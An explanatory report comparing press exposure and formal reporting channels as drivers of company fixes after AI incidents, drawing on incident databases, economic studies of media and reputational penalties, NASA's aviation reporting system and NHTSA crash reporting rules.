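# Press exposure and formal reporting as drivers of fixes after AI incidents

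## What counts as an incident, a report and a fix

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm, such as a driverless car hitting a cyclist or a scoring program wrongly cutting off a family's benefits. The company that built or runs the system can learn of the harm from the press or through a formal reporting channel, which is a set procedure for telling a company, a regulator or an independent body. People who design reporting rules disagree about whether press coverage or formal reporting leads companies to fix the fault.

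An invented case shows why it is hard to tell from the order of events what led to a fix. On 3 March a mother writes to the maker of a homework chatbot that it has been giving her son dangerous dieting advice, and she gets an automatic reply. On 9 June a newspaper asks the company to comment on the same conversations. The company blocks the topic on 11 June, and the article appears the next day. The company's engineers may have been working on the change since April, possibly because of the complaint, although the timing makes the newspaper look responsible. Blocking the topic may also leave the underlying fault in place. Other parents may have reported other faults that no newspaper ever pursued.

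### Incidents and near misses

Two definitions of "AI incident" are in wide use, and they part ways over harm that did not quite happen.

The broader definition comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that grew out of a spreadsheet begun in 2018. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. The harm is "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on it. To decide whether a system is implicated, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it, so the system need not be the main cause. Deliberate misuse counts as well as malfunction, which is one reason the database uses the word "incident". In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident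 Reports*, McGregor (2026) recalls rejecting "accidents" and "failures" because they leave out intended harms, and "hazards" because a hazard is not an event.

The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if harm has occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Events that "could plausibly lead" to such harm, including near misses, are classed as AI hazards.

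A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Whether the AIID counts one as an incident depends on what prevented the harm. If a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, Atherton and McGregor count a near harm and therefore an incident. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually do not, because a built-in safeguard worked. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) gives the real example of Uber's autonomous cars running red lights, which is AIID incident 8 and would presumably be a hazard in the OECD's terms. Aviation, which inspired the AIID, uses the words differently. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) explains that a cockpit fire the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", but it becomes an "accident"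 if it burns them.

There is no settled definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition and notes that no consensus existed as of July 2025. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still putting forward "proposed categories" in May 2026. Legislators have mostly defined narrower terms, such as "serious incident" in the EU AI Act.

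Whether near misses count as incidents affects any comparison of press and formal reporting. A near miss usually has no victim who could talk to a journalist, and often only the company's own staff know that it happened. A count that excludes near misses therefore drops many of the cases in which a private report was the only possible route to a fix. Including them helps less if the entries come from the news. When coders for the AI Incident Database classified an early batch of incidents, for example, they marked 15 as near misses and 41 as harm caused, and left 44 as unclear. Other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses to detect trouble, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

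### Reports and channels

"Report" has at least two meanings in this field. In the AIID, a report is a source document, so ten news articles about one crash count as ten reports and one incident. A rise in AIID reports may therefore only reflect heavy news coverage of a single event. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) uses "incident reporting" to mean formal notification to a designated authority, which it distinguishes from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments.

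News of an incident travels by six main channels.

| Channel | Who tells whom | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the company | A user or victim tells the maker or the business running the system | Usually nobody |
| Confidential disclosure | A researcher, customer or employee privately tells the company or an independent body | Nobody, unless the parties have agreed on later publication |
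| Mandatory report | The company tells a regulator because the law obliges it to | The public, if the regulator publishes |
| Whistleblowing | An insider goes over the employer's head to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist | Depends on the recipient |
| Court case | A victim or a public authority sues | Anyone who reads the filings, unless a court seals them |
| Press exposure | A news organisation publishes, or a journalist asks for comment beforehand | The public, on publication |

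Companies depend on people to report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents.

One channel can also lead to another. A complaint that the company ignores can become a lawsuit, and a reporter who reads the filings can write a story about it. The AIID's editors attach later documents to the original record. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, they add the regulator's notice as another report on the same incident. This is sensible, but a single record can then contain reports from several channels, and only their order in time hints at which one led the company to act.

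### What counts as a fix

Remediation is whatever anyone does about an incident, from stopping the harm to compensating the people it hurt. It helps to think of it as a ladder of five rungs, here with the homework chatbot as the example:

1. Acknowledgement. The company admits that the chatbot gave the advice and says what it knows about why.
2. Containment. It stops the visible harm with a quick measure, such as blocking the topic, without correcting the cause.
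3. Root-cause fix. It removes the fault itself, perhaps by retraining the model so that it no longer gives such advice under any wording.
4. Redress. It apologises to the family, refunds or compensates them, or pays for care.
5. Prevention elsewhere. It checks its other products for the same fault and changes how it tests new ones, or other companies do so after hearing of the case.

A company can skip steps, for example by quietly paying a family and changing nothing, or by repairing a model without admitting that anything was wrong. Containment needs the most careful treatment because it is quick, visible and easy to announce as a fix.

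Existing records do not fit this ladder neatly. Atherton and McGregor sort responses to incidents into six types: containment, correction, investigation, accountability, redress and governance change. "Correction" includes both replacing a defective court filing, which repairs one bad output, and updating a model, which may remove the fault. Investigations and fines come from outside the company and do not repair anything by themselves. A study that counts every "response" as a fix will therefore overcount fixes.

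The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* sets a stricter standard. It defines a response as a public statement by the responsible organisation that typically covers what happened, why, what the organisation is doing to remedy it, and how it will prevent a recurrence. Both of its examples fall short on prevention. After a Knightscope security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy in a Californian shopping centre in 2016, the company apologised and dealt with the people involved, but gave few details about how it would avoid another collision. Facebook responded to a network of fake accounts that used AI-generated faces by removing several hundred accounts, pages and groups. This was a containment measure, and Facebook's statement also lacked details on prevention.

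### Five dates

Comparing how quickly press exposure and formal reporting lead to fixes requires five dates: when the harm began, when the company learned of it, when someone made a formal report, when the press published, and when the fix came. If containment and the root-cause fix came at different times, each needs its own date.

The time from the start of the harm to the company learning of it measures detection. The time from then until the fix measures how quickly the company acted, whatever prompted it. The time from formal report to publication is the most useful here, because during that period the company had only the private report to respond to. If a year passed with no change and the fix came within a week of the article, that is fairly good evidence that press exposure drove the fix. If the article came two days after the report, the sequence can't show which of them prompted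 the fix.

In the chatbot case, the complaint was filed 98 days before the newspaper called for comment. The block came two days after the call and one day before the article was published. A researcher who had only the publication date would credit the block to the complaint. Press exposure therefore has to include the request for comment, even though outsiders seldom learn when a journalist made it.

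Public records rarely hold all five dates. The AIID keeps one principal date per incident. Its editors use the date of the harmful event if they can find it, then the date harm first occurred, then lawsuit and complaint dates, and finally the publication date of the main source. If an incident is dated by publication, the recorded gap between harm and publication is always zero. Where better dates exist, the gap can be long. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles.

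The European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's start date, end date and date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that "end date" could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Some incidents have no clear dates to report. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. Paeth and colleagues find it unclear when the authorities began using the algorithm in their decisions. They find it just as hard to say when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care.

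### Three questions that look like one

"Do companies only fix things when the press notices?" combines three questions that have different answers. As an invented example, suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harms in a year.

| | Company fixes it | Company does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press covers the harm first | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Press never covers it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

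What share of fixes follow press coverage? Here it is 20 out of 115, or about 17%.

Companies fixed 40% of the harms that the press covered and 10% of the rest. This gap would show how much coverage raises the chance of a fix only if the two groups of harms were otherwise alike, which is doubtful. Journalists prefer severe and well-documented cases, and companies might have fixed many of those anyway.

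Of every 1,000 harms, 145 get press coverage, a fix or both. The other 855 get neither, and comparing press exposure with formal reporting will mean little to the people affected by them.

Most fixes can follow press coverage even if coverage has no effect on whether companies fix a harm. If the press covered 900 of the 1,000 harms, and companies fixed a tenth of the covered harms and a tenth of the rest, 90% of fixes would follow coverage.

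If a researcher can see only harms that reached the news, only the top row of the table remains, where every fix follows coverage because every incident was covered. The researcher misses the 95 fixes made without coverage and has no comparison group. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the visible cases differ systematically from the invisible ones. Abraham and colleagues describe a related problem with raw incident counts, which mix the true frequency of harm, how widely people use the systems, and the chance that anyone observes and reports what happened.

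### How the incident databases gather their entries

All three of the main public collections depend on publicity, though to different degrees.

The AIID started with more than 1,000 documents from the popular, trade and academic press. According to the AI Incident Database, collectors found part of the early data by searching Google and opening the promising links on the first three pages of results. Anyone can now submit a document for human editors to review, and the total had reached 6,173 reports by May 2026. For the main source of a new record, the editors prefer a primary public document, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice, followed by independent reporting. Every source has to be public, so a complaint that the company settled in private cannot be included. Atherton and McGregor expect the archive to over-represent prominent companies, wealthy countries and English-language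 reporting, and possibly to under-represent harms inside private organisations. They warn researchers against treating it as a census.

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) defines an incident as an event that, among other things, "becomes public", though the harm may be only potential. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) describes it as the largest crowdsourced collection of AI incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, counted 1,009 incidents and 411 broader "issues" in September 2024, and list "Media trigger(s)" among its data fields. They also object to some entries, including one about smog from the gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI, a harm caused by the AI industry but hardly by an AI system.

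The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on news alone. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the commercial service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. They classify each event first from a summary and then article by article, and the event gets the most common label. The OECD plans to add open submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions as sources.

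The monitor gathers articles on an event for only four days, to catch the peak of coverage, and currently writes the event's summary when it adds the entry. It is likely to list later articles as a separate event. If a company announces a fix in the second week, the entry for the original harm will probably not mention it.

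## The case that publicity is what makes companies act

A company usually loses little by ignoring a private complaint. The person who complained can cancel only one subscription and seldom has the money for a lawsuit, and nobody else knows about the fault. People who believe that publicity gets faults fixed argue that companies often know what is wrong, but that a fix costs them more than the complaint does until the fault becomes public.

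### The manager's calculation

Economists have worked out the argument for companies that cheat their shareholders. Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2006), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, imagine a manager weighing a decision that would benefit her but could damage her reputation or bring a legal penalty. She holds back only if

B < p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + … + πP

B is the benefit she expects. Each audience whose opinion matters to her, such as customers or investors, has its own p and R. Here p is the chance that the audience hears what she did and believes it, and R is how much she would lose if its opinion of her fell. In the last term, π is the chance of legal enforcement and P is the penalty.

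News coverage can raise every quantity on the right. Publication raises p, though only among people who read the newspaper and trust it. Hostile coverage raises R. When the press revealed the pay of Richard Grasso, then chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, even pro-business papers were scathing, and many of the directors who had approved the pay turned against it. Coverage raises π because it makes officials look bad for not acting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, began asking about the exchange's pay practices only after the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about them. Coverage can also raise P, since juries and officials with discretion over a penalty read the news.

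Suppose that retraining the homework chatbot's model would cost its maker $3 million (all figures in this example are invented). The company saves that money if it leaves the fault alone. It sells to parents and schools, and a regulator could fine it.

| | Expected cost before an article | Expected cost after it |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 2% × $20m = $0.4m | 30% × $25m = $7.5m |
| Schools | 5% × $10m = $0.5m | 60% × $12m = $7.2m |
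| Regulator | 1% × $30m = $0.3m | 5% × $40m = $2.0m |
| Total | $1.2m | $16.7m |

Before the article, leaving the fault in place costs less than the $3 million repair, so the manager does nothing. Afterwards, leaving it costs more than five times as much as the repair, so she retrains the model. Most of the increase comes from the number of people the article reaches. If it had only told more parents and schools, without making anyone angrier or prompting the regulator to act, leaving the fault would still cost $12.3 million.

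The prospect of an article can be enough to prompt a fix. If the manager sees a one-in-five chance that a newspaper will find the story, her expected cost is $4.3 million, so she retrains in advance. With these figures, she would do so at any chance above about 12%. This is probably the best argument for the position, because it means publicity can explain fixes that no newspaper ever reported. It is also very hard to test, because a company that fears exposure looks the same from outside as one that takes complaints seriously.

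However, the manager will spend $3 million only if nothing cheaper satisfies her critics. If blocking the topic costs $50,000, and parents and schools stop worrying once she announces it, she will block the topic and keep the faulty model. The inequality therefore implies that publicity gets a response, but that response may be containment rather than a root-cause fix.

Dyck and colleagues also argue that coverage should matter most when the newspaper reaches audiences the company cares about and those audiences believe it. Companies have more to lose if they depend on repeat customers or need a good name now, for example because they are about to raise money. In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, a later post about the same research, Zingales adds that coverage works only when the conduct breaks widely accepted norms. A chatbot that gives a child dangerous dieting advice plainly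 breaks such norms, but a change to a search engine's ranking may not, even if it ruins a small publisher.

### Russian companies and the foreign press

Dyck and colleagues tested the theory on Russia between 1999 and 2002, where the press's effect would be easier to see because almost nothing else restrained managers. Abuses of shareholders were common and blatant, and the courts were easy to corrupt. For example, on the day of a shareholders' meeting, the oil company Tomskneft moved it to a place that outside investors could not reach in time to vote.

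The researchers drew their cases from a weekly bulletin in which Troika Dialog, a Moscow investment bank, described corporate decisions that might hurt outside investors. They began with 480 entries, removed repeats, trivial matters and unclear cases, and kept 98. Many of these were share issues that sold stock cheaply to insiders and so shrank everyone else's stake. They read the press for the following year to see what became of each decision. Eleven cases drew a significant response, such as a reversal or a change of chief executive, and in 17 more the shareholders got partial redress. Together these make 28 "reversals", loosely defined, or 29% of the sample.

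The *Wall Street Journal* or the *Financial Times* covered 17 of the 98 violations around the time they came to light. Companies reversed 59% of those, against 22% of the other 81. The percentages translate into these approximate counts:

| | Reversed | Not reversed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either paper covered it | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Neither paper covered it | 18 | 63 | 81 |
| Total | 28 | 70 | 98 |

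Decisions that the two papers covered were more than two and a half times as likely to be reversed as those they did not cover. But the papers covered so few cases that 18 of the 28 reversals, nearly two thirds, happened without coverage. A large effect of coverage therefore does not mean that most fixes need it. If companies would have reversed 22% of the covered decisions anyway, about four of the ten reversals that followed coverage would have happened without it, and roughly six of the 28 can be credited to the foreign press. If the papers had covered the other 81 cases with the same success, there would have been about 30 more reversals, but that assumption is generous, because editors had passed over those stories.

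The 81 cases were also public, since every violation in the sample had appeared in the bank's bulletin. The study therefore compares wide publicity with narrow publicity and cannot show what happens to a fault that nobody publishes. The bank stopped producing the bulletin in 2002 after clients who disliked the bad publicity lobbied against it.

Because severity could explain part of the gap between 59% and 22%, the researchers controlled for the type and size of the violation and the company's size, industry and foreign ownership. Each additional article in the two newspapers still raised the chance of full redress by about five percentage points.

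Coverage in Russian-language papers had no detectable effect. One of those papers, *Vedomosti*, was a joint venture of the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times* and presumably as credible as its parents, but only Russians read it. Dyck and colleagues conclude that the foreign audience mattered more than the paper's credibility. Russian companies wanted capital and a good reputation in the West, and a bad reputation at home did them little harm. In the inequality, a high p has almost no effect when R is close to zero.

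To better isolate the effect of coverage, the researchers needed an instrument, which is something that changes how much coverage a violation gets without otherwise changing its outcome. They used the shareholdings of the Hermitage Fund, a large foreign investor in Russia. The fund researched abuses at companies it partly owned and passed simplified accounts to Western reporters. It had no reason to do this for companies it held no shares in. The researchers used its holdings at the end of 1998, before most of the violations, so that it could not have picked companies because a scandal was under way. Violations at companies where the fund had a larger stake got more coverage, and that extra coverage still raised the chance of a reversal.

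Chicago Booth, the business school where Zingales teaches, illustrates the method with two companies that tried to issue cheap shares to insiders in 1998. The fund had a significant stake in the oil holding company Sidanco and none in the Moscow telephone company MGTS. Sidanco's plan drew 14 articles in the credible international press, and the company abandoned the plan. MGTS's plan drew three, all in the *Financial Times*, and its share issue went through.

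The instrument overstates the effect of press coverage if some of the fund's other pressure would have worked without newspapers. Besides talking to reporters, the fund sued, and at the gas company Gazprom it helped gather the votes that shareholders needed to demand an independent audit. The lawsuits are unlikely to explain much, though. William Browder, who ran the fund, said that it had lost 31 of 32 cases in the Russian courts and filed them largely for the attention. Filing also protected journalists, who could repeat an allegation from a court document with less fear of a libel suit.

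The causes of the reversals matter for comparing press exposure with formal reporting. Dyck and colleagues judge that a regulator was the main force in 36% of them and a politician in 14%. In 29%, coverage strengthened existing opponents of the decision, and in 21% the company seems to have reversed its decision on its own. These shares appear to describe all 28 reversals, including those that the two foreign papers never covered, so they can't show that the press prompted the officials to act in every case.

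Publicity fairly clearly did prompt action in some cases. On 25 October 2000 the *Financial Times* reported that relatives and associates of Gazprom's managers owned more than half of a construction company to which Gazprom gave large contracts. Two days later the Russian securities commission confirmed that it had asked Gazprom for an explanation. The fund had pieced the wider story together partly from the commission's own database, so the commission already had information in its files, and it acted when the story became public. Browder also recalled that the head of the commission asked him to raise particular points in the press, because an official who feared powerful businessmen could respond to a scandal but could not be seen to start one. Browder had an interest in telling it this way, but his account fits the timing at Gazprom.

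There is also some evidence of deterrence. Among companies in which the fund held shares, the proportion committing a violation in a half-year fell from 15% to zero over the period, compared with a fall from 4% to under 1% among the others. This is what one would expect if managers were learning to fear exposure, though conduct improved in both groups.

Dyck and colleagues do not expect their figures to apply outside Russia. The country had defaulted on its debts in 1998, and its companies badly needed foreign money. Managers who had grown up with a Soviet press had little idea how to handle a hostile one. AI companies often need to raise money too, but they employ professionals to answer journalists, so a five-point gain per article would be a poor guide to their behaviour.

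### What lost trust costs

If publicity works by threatening a company's reputation, the threat has to be large. Researchers measure this threat by how the company's share price changes when news of misconduct comes out. They subtract the fines and damages that investors can expect the company to pay, and treat the rest as a reputational penalty, which is the loss the company suffers because customers, investors or partners trust it less.

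*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 US federal enforcement actions against companies for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and fewer than half of the companies paid any. When the misconduct came to light, companies lost 38% of their market value on average, which would be $380 million for a company worth $1 billion. About $93 million of that would correct a share price that the false accounts had inflated, and about $33 million would reflect expected legal penalties. The remaining $253 million or so would be lost reputation, more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

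However, accounting fraud is close to a best case for the theory, because its victims are investors, who also set the share price. The sample also includes only companies that the authorities caught.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) uses cleaner data on a wider range of misconduct. In the United States, news of a case comes out over months or years. British financial regulators at the time normally announced nothing until a case was over, then published the finding and penalty together. From 341 such announcements between 2001 and 2011, the researchers kept 40 that concerned listed companies and had not leaked beforehand. Over the three days around the announcement, the companies' shares fell by an average of 1.68% beyond what the wider market would explain. Fines came to 0.15% of market value and compensation to 0.12%, leaving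 a reputational loss of 1.41%. Armour and colleagues describe this loss as nearly nine times the fines. Based on their averages, it is about five times fines and compensation combined.

The size of the payment was not detectably related to the reputational loss. A regulator's published finding can apparently hurt a company even when the fine is trivial, which supports the case for publicity. But in both studies a public authority had investigated, and the British announcements gave its final conclusion, so investors had good reason to believe what they read. They have less reason to believe a newspaper's disputed allegation about a chatbot, and neither ratio shows what such an allegation would cost the company.

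### Harm to people who are not customers

Armour and colleagues also divided their cases by who was harmed. In 26 cases, the company wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products or withholding news from shareholders. Shares in these companies fell by 2.62% on average. In the other 14, the harm fell on people who did no business with the company, for example when a bank broke rules against money laundering. Shares in those companies rose by 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The size of the fines does not explain the difference, since fines were slightly larger for harm to outsiders.

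Fourteen cases is a small sample, but the result held when the researchers added less clean cases, bringing the total to 23. Research on companies that broke environmental rules found something similar. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova of work by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, expected legal penalties mostly accounted for what shareholders lost, and the reputational loss was indistinguishable from zero. The explanation is that customers leave a bank that cheats its customers, because they could be next, whereas a bank that handles a dictator's money may serve them as well as before.

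This is a serious problem for the view that publicity makes AI companies act, because many of the people AI systems harm never chose to use them. An employer buys a hiring program, and the applicants it wrongly rejects bear the harm. A government buys a fraud detector, and a family it wrongly flags loses its benefits. In the invented example, if the fault hurt only people whom parents and schools didn't identify with, the amounts in those two rows would fall to almost nothing. The regulator's row would still be $2 million after the article, so the manager would leave the fault alone and save her $3 million.

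The distinction between customers and outsiders is less clear for AI than for banking, though. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, passengers may reasonably wonder about their own safety. A company can also lose employees or government contracts over harm to strangers, and Dyck and colleagues think that managers dislike being cast as villains even when it costs shareholders nothing. Publicity probably protects outsiders when customers learn something about the product from the injury, or when it embarrasses an official with the power to act. Armour and colleagues argue in a column for VoxEU, an economics policy site, that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties, because the market will not punish the company for harming them.

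### Share prices after AI incidents

Only a few studies have looked for a reputational penalty after AI incidents. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the companies' value fell. The fall was larger for small companies and for more recent failures, so the penalty may be growing. Value fell most when systems were inaccurate, followed by when they were unsafe, breached privacy or were unfair, in that order. This is roughly what one would expect from the research on banks, since an inaccurate service fails the customers who use it, while the people harmed by an unfair one are often applicants or suspects rather than customers.

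*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger average loss of 21.04% after AI incidents at five US firms. With so few firms, one bad week at one company can change the average a lot, so the figure is closer to an anecdote than an estimate. The wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days from the same incidents.

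Other research suggests that investors worry about some AI harms and not others, even before any particular incident. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied the two weeks after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They excluded technology firms to focus on companies that adopt AI rather than develop it. Companies with poor environmental, social and governance ratings did four percentage points worse than highly rated ones, and ratings for privacy and data security mattered most. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) analyzes 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025 and likewise finds that the effect on share returns depends on the type of risk.

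Company filings suggest which harms companies ignore. US companies must warn investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so if a company's filings omit a harm, the company probably does not expect to pay for it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to filings that the responsible companies made before and after them. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for 2% of incidents that damaged public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Filings by Google's parent company covered the type of risk involved in the first incident but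 not the second.

A company may accept a fall in its share price without repairing anything. There is some evidence that investors' attention can change conduct. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research which found that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a study by Jiang and colleagues, in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Companies that disclose may differ in other ways that explain this result. But if disclosure itself reduces the reaction, a company can limit the fall in its share price by adding a paragraph to its annual report, without fixing the system.

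## The case for formal reporting without publicity

Newspapers can press a company only about faults they have heard of, and the company's own staff are often the first to notice a fault. An engineer who sees a model leak a customer's data can describe the failure in detail, sometimes before it has hurt anyone. She is unlikely to report it if she could lose her job for doing so, and even less likely if the report could end up in a newspaper. Supporters of formal reporting therefore want to promise insiders that nobody will use their reports against them, and to send the information straight to someone who can fix the fault. They also argue that even an accurate news story rarely contains the technical facts engineers need to fix the root cause.

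Their main example is the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning anyone else's. Connell (2016), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, adds that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had also heard about the near miss. NASA's other accounts mention only the airline. If Connell is right, a private report had reached the regulator and still did not prevent the crash.

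### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and soon asked NASA to receive the reports, because people would tell more to an agency that could not punish them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

If a confusing chart leads an airline pilot to fly 400 feet above her assigned altitude, she can send NASA a report online or by post. Controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else can too. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, 53% of them from airline and air taxi pilots.

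When an airline employee submits a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If it concerns a crime or an accident, which the system doesn't cover, NASA passes it to the authorities with her name attached. Otherwise, an analyst may call her to clarify details. NASA then stamps the strip of the form with her name on it, returns it to her and keeps no copy. The analysts remove anything else that could identify her or her airline, and NASA destroys the original.

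If analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) think a reported chart looks dangerous, they alert whoever can correct it. The report may also go into a public database, which describes the hazard without naming the people involved. Journalists can use the database like anyone else, and media organisations made 12 of the requests for NASA staff to search it between 2014 and 2023.

The stamped strip gives the pilot a reason to report. If the FAA later spots her mistake in radar data, it may still find that she broke a rule. But FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises no fine and no suspension of her licence if she meets four conditions:

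- she broke the rule by accident;
- the case involved no crime, no accident and no sign that she is unfit to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years;
- she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it.

The FAA may not use a pilot's report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as evidence against her. She is better off filing even if she thinks nobody noticed her mistake. A pilot who broke a rule on purpose gets no such protection. Hooey (2021) stresses in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* that ASRS is neither a whistleblowing system nor a means of holding anyone to account. It would be the wrong tool for dealing with a company that knows about a fault and has decided not to fix it.

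### What became of the alerts

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Alerts have become rarer relative to reports. In the scheme's first three months, 1,464 reports led to 130 alerts, or one for every 11, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account of the scheme's work. In 2015 the ratio was about one to 480. Many later reports probably described slips by the person reporting or hazards that NASA already knew about.

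Connell gives figures on what the recipients of NASA's alerts did. NASA sent 2,212 alerts between 2006 and 2015 and received 939 responses. The numbers in the right-hand column are calculated from her percentages.

| Response | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Took action because of the alert | 21% | 197 |
| Began action because of the alert, not yet finished | 11% | 103 |
| Had begun action before the alert came | 15% | 141 |
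| Still investigating | 5% | 47 |
| Disputed the facts | 22% | 207 |
| Had too little information to act | 12% | 113 |
| Other, such as seeing no problem or having no authority | 14% | 131 |

The number of completed actions was equal to about 9% of the 2,212 alerts, or 14% if unfinished actions count. These figures are rough because several recipients can reply to one alert, and some who never replied may have acted. The removal of names and details may help explain why 12% had too little information to act on.

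Manufacturers seem to have replied less often than other recipients. In eight of the ten years, the response rate was higher with manufacturers excluded. This is a bad sign for AI, where most alerts would presumably go to the companies that build the models.

The fixes in that nine per cent are of a kind that publicity would hardly ever produce. In 2023 an alert about confusing taxiway markings led Los Angeles airport to say that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert led the FAA to promise a corrected chart, because two of its charts gave different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting. Newspapers would probably not have covered either problem. Both promised fixes would address the root cause, since the confusing marking or chart was itself the fault.

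NASA calls the number of accidents ASRS has prevented unknowable. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, credit it with contributing to a 95% fall in commercial aviation deaths over two decades, but the fall is weak evidence of ASRS's effect because aircraft, training and regulation also changed over that period.

### Investigating a crash

ASRS excludes accidents, which go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. ASRS gathers thousands of short, voluntary accounts, while the NTSB may spend a year on one crash and publishes its findings. The NTSB can't order changes, so it issues recommendations.

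The collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025 shows what such an investigation can find. An army helicopter hit an airliner, and all 67 people on board the two aircraft died. The controller had told the helicopter crew that the jet was "circling" to a particular runway. Homendy (2026) explained to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the helicopter's voice recorder showed the crew never received that word. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that". A reporter with only the controller's side of the conversation would have thought that the crew heard both messages.

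The investigators also faulted the route itself, because a helicopter flying along the riverbank at the recommended maximum height would pass about 75 feet below a jet landing on that runway. On 11 March the NTSB urgently recommended closing that stretch of the route whenever the runway was in use. On 14 March the FAA removed the stretch from its charts altogether.

Three days is very fast, but the FAA had already restricted the airspace right after the crash, which had drawn national attention. The case is good evidence that an independent investigator can find the right fix, but much weaker evidence that the investigator's report alone would have got the fix made.

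### Crash reports for automated driving

US road-safety rules offer a closer comparison for AI. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* distinguishes automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving, from driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. The reporting rules apply if either kind of system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. Companies must report a crash involving driver assistance if it led to a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated air bag, or if the vehicle hit someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving, they must also report some crashes that only damaged property.

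Since June 2025, NHTSA's order has given companies five days to report the worst crashes and required them to report the rest monthly. They must report a crash even if they have not verified the account of it or disagree with it. Unlike ASRS, the order gives them no immunity. NHTSA can open an investigation based on the reports, and if it finds a safety defect, it can have the vehicles repaired or taken off the road.

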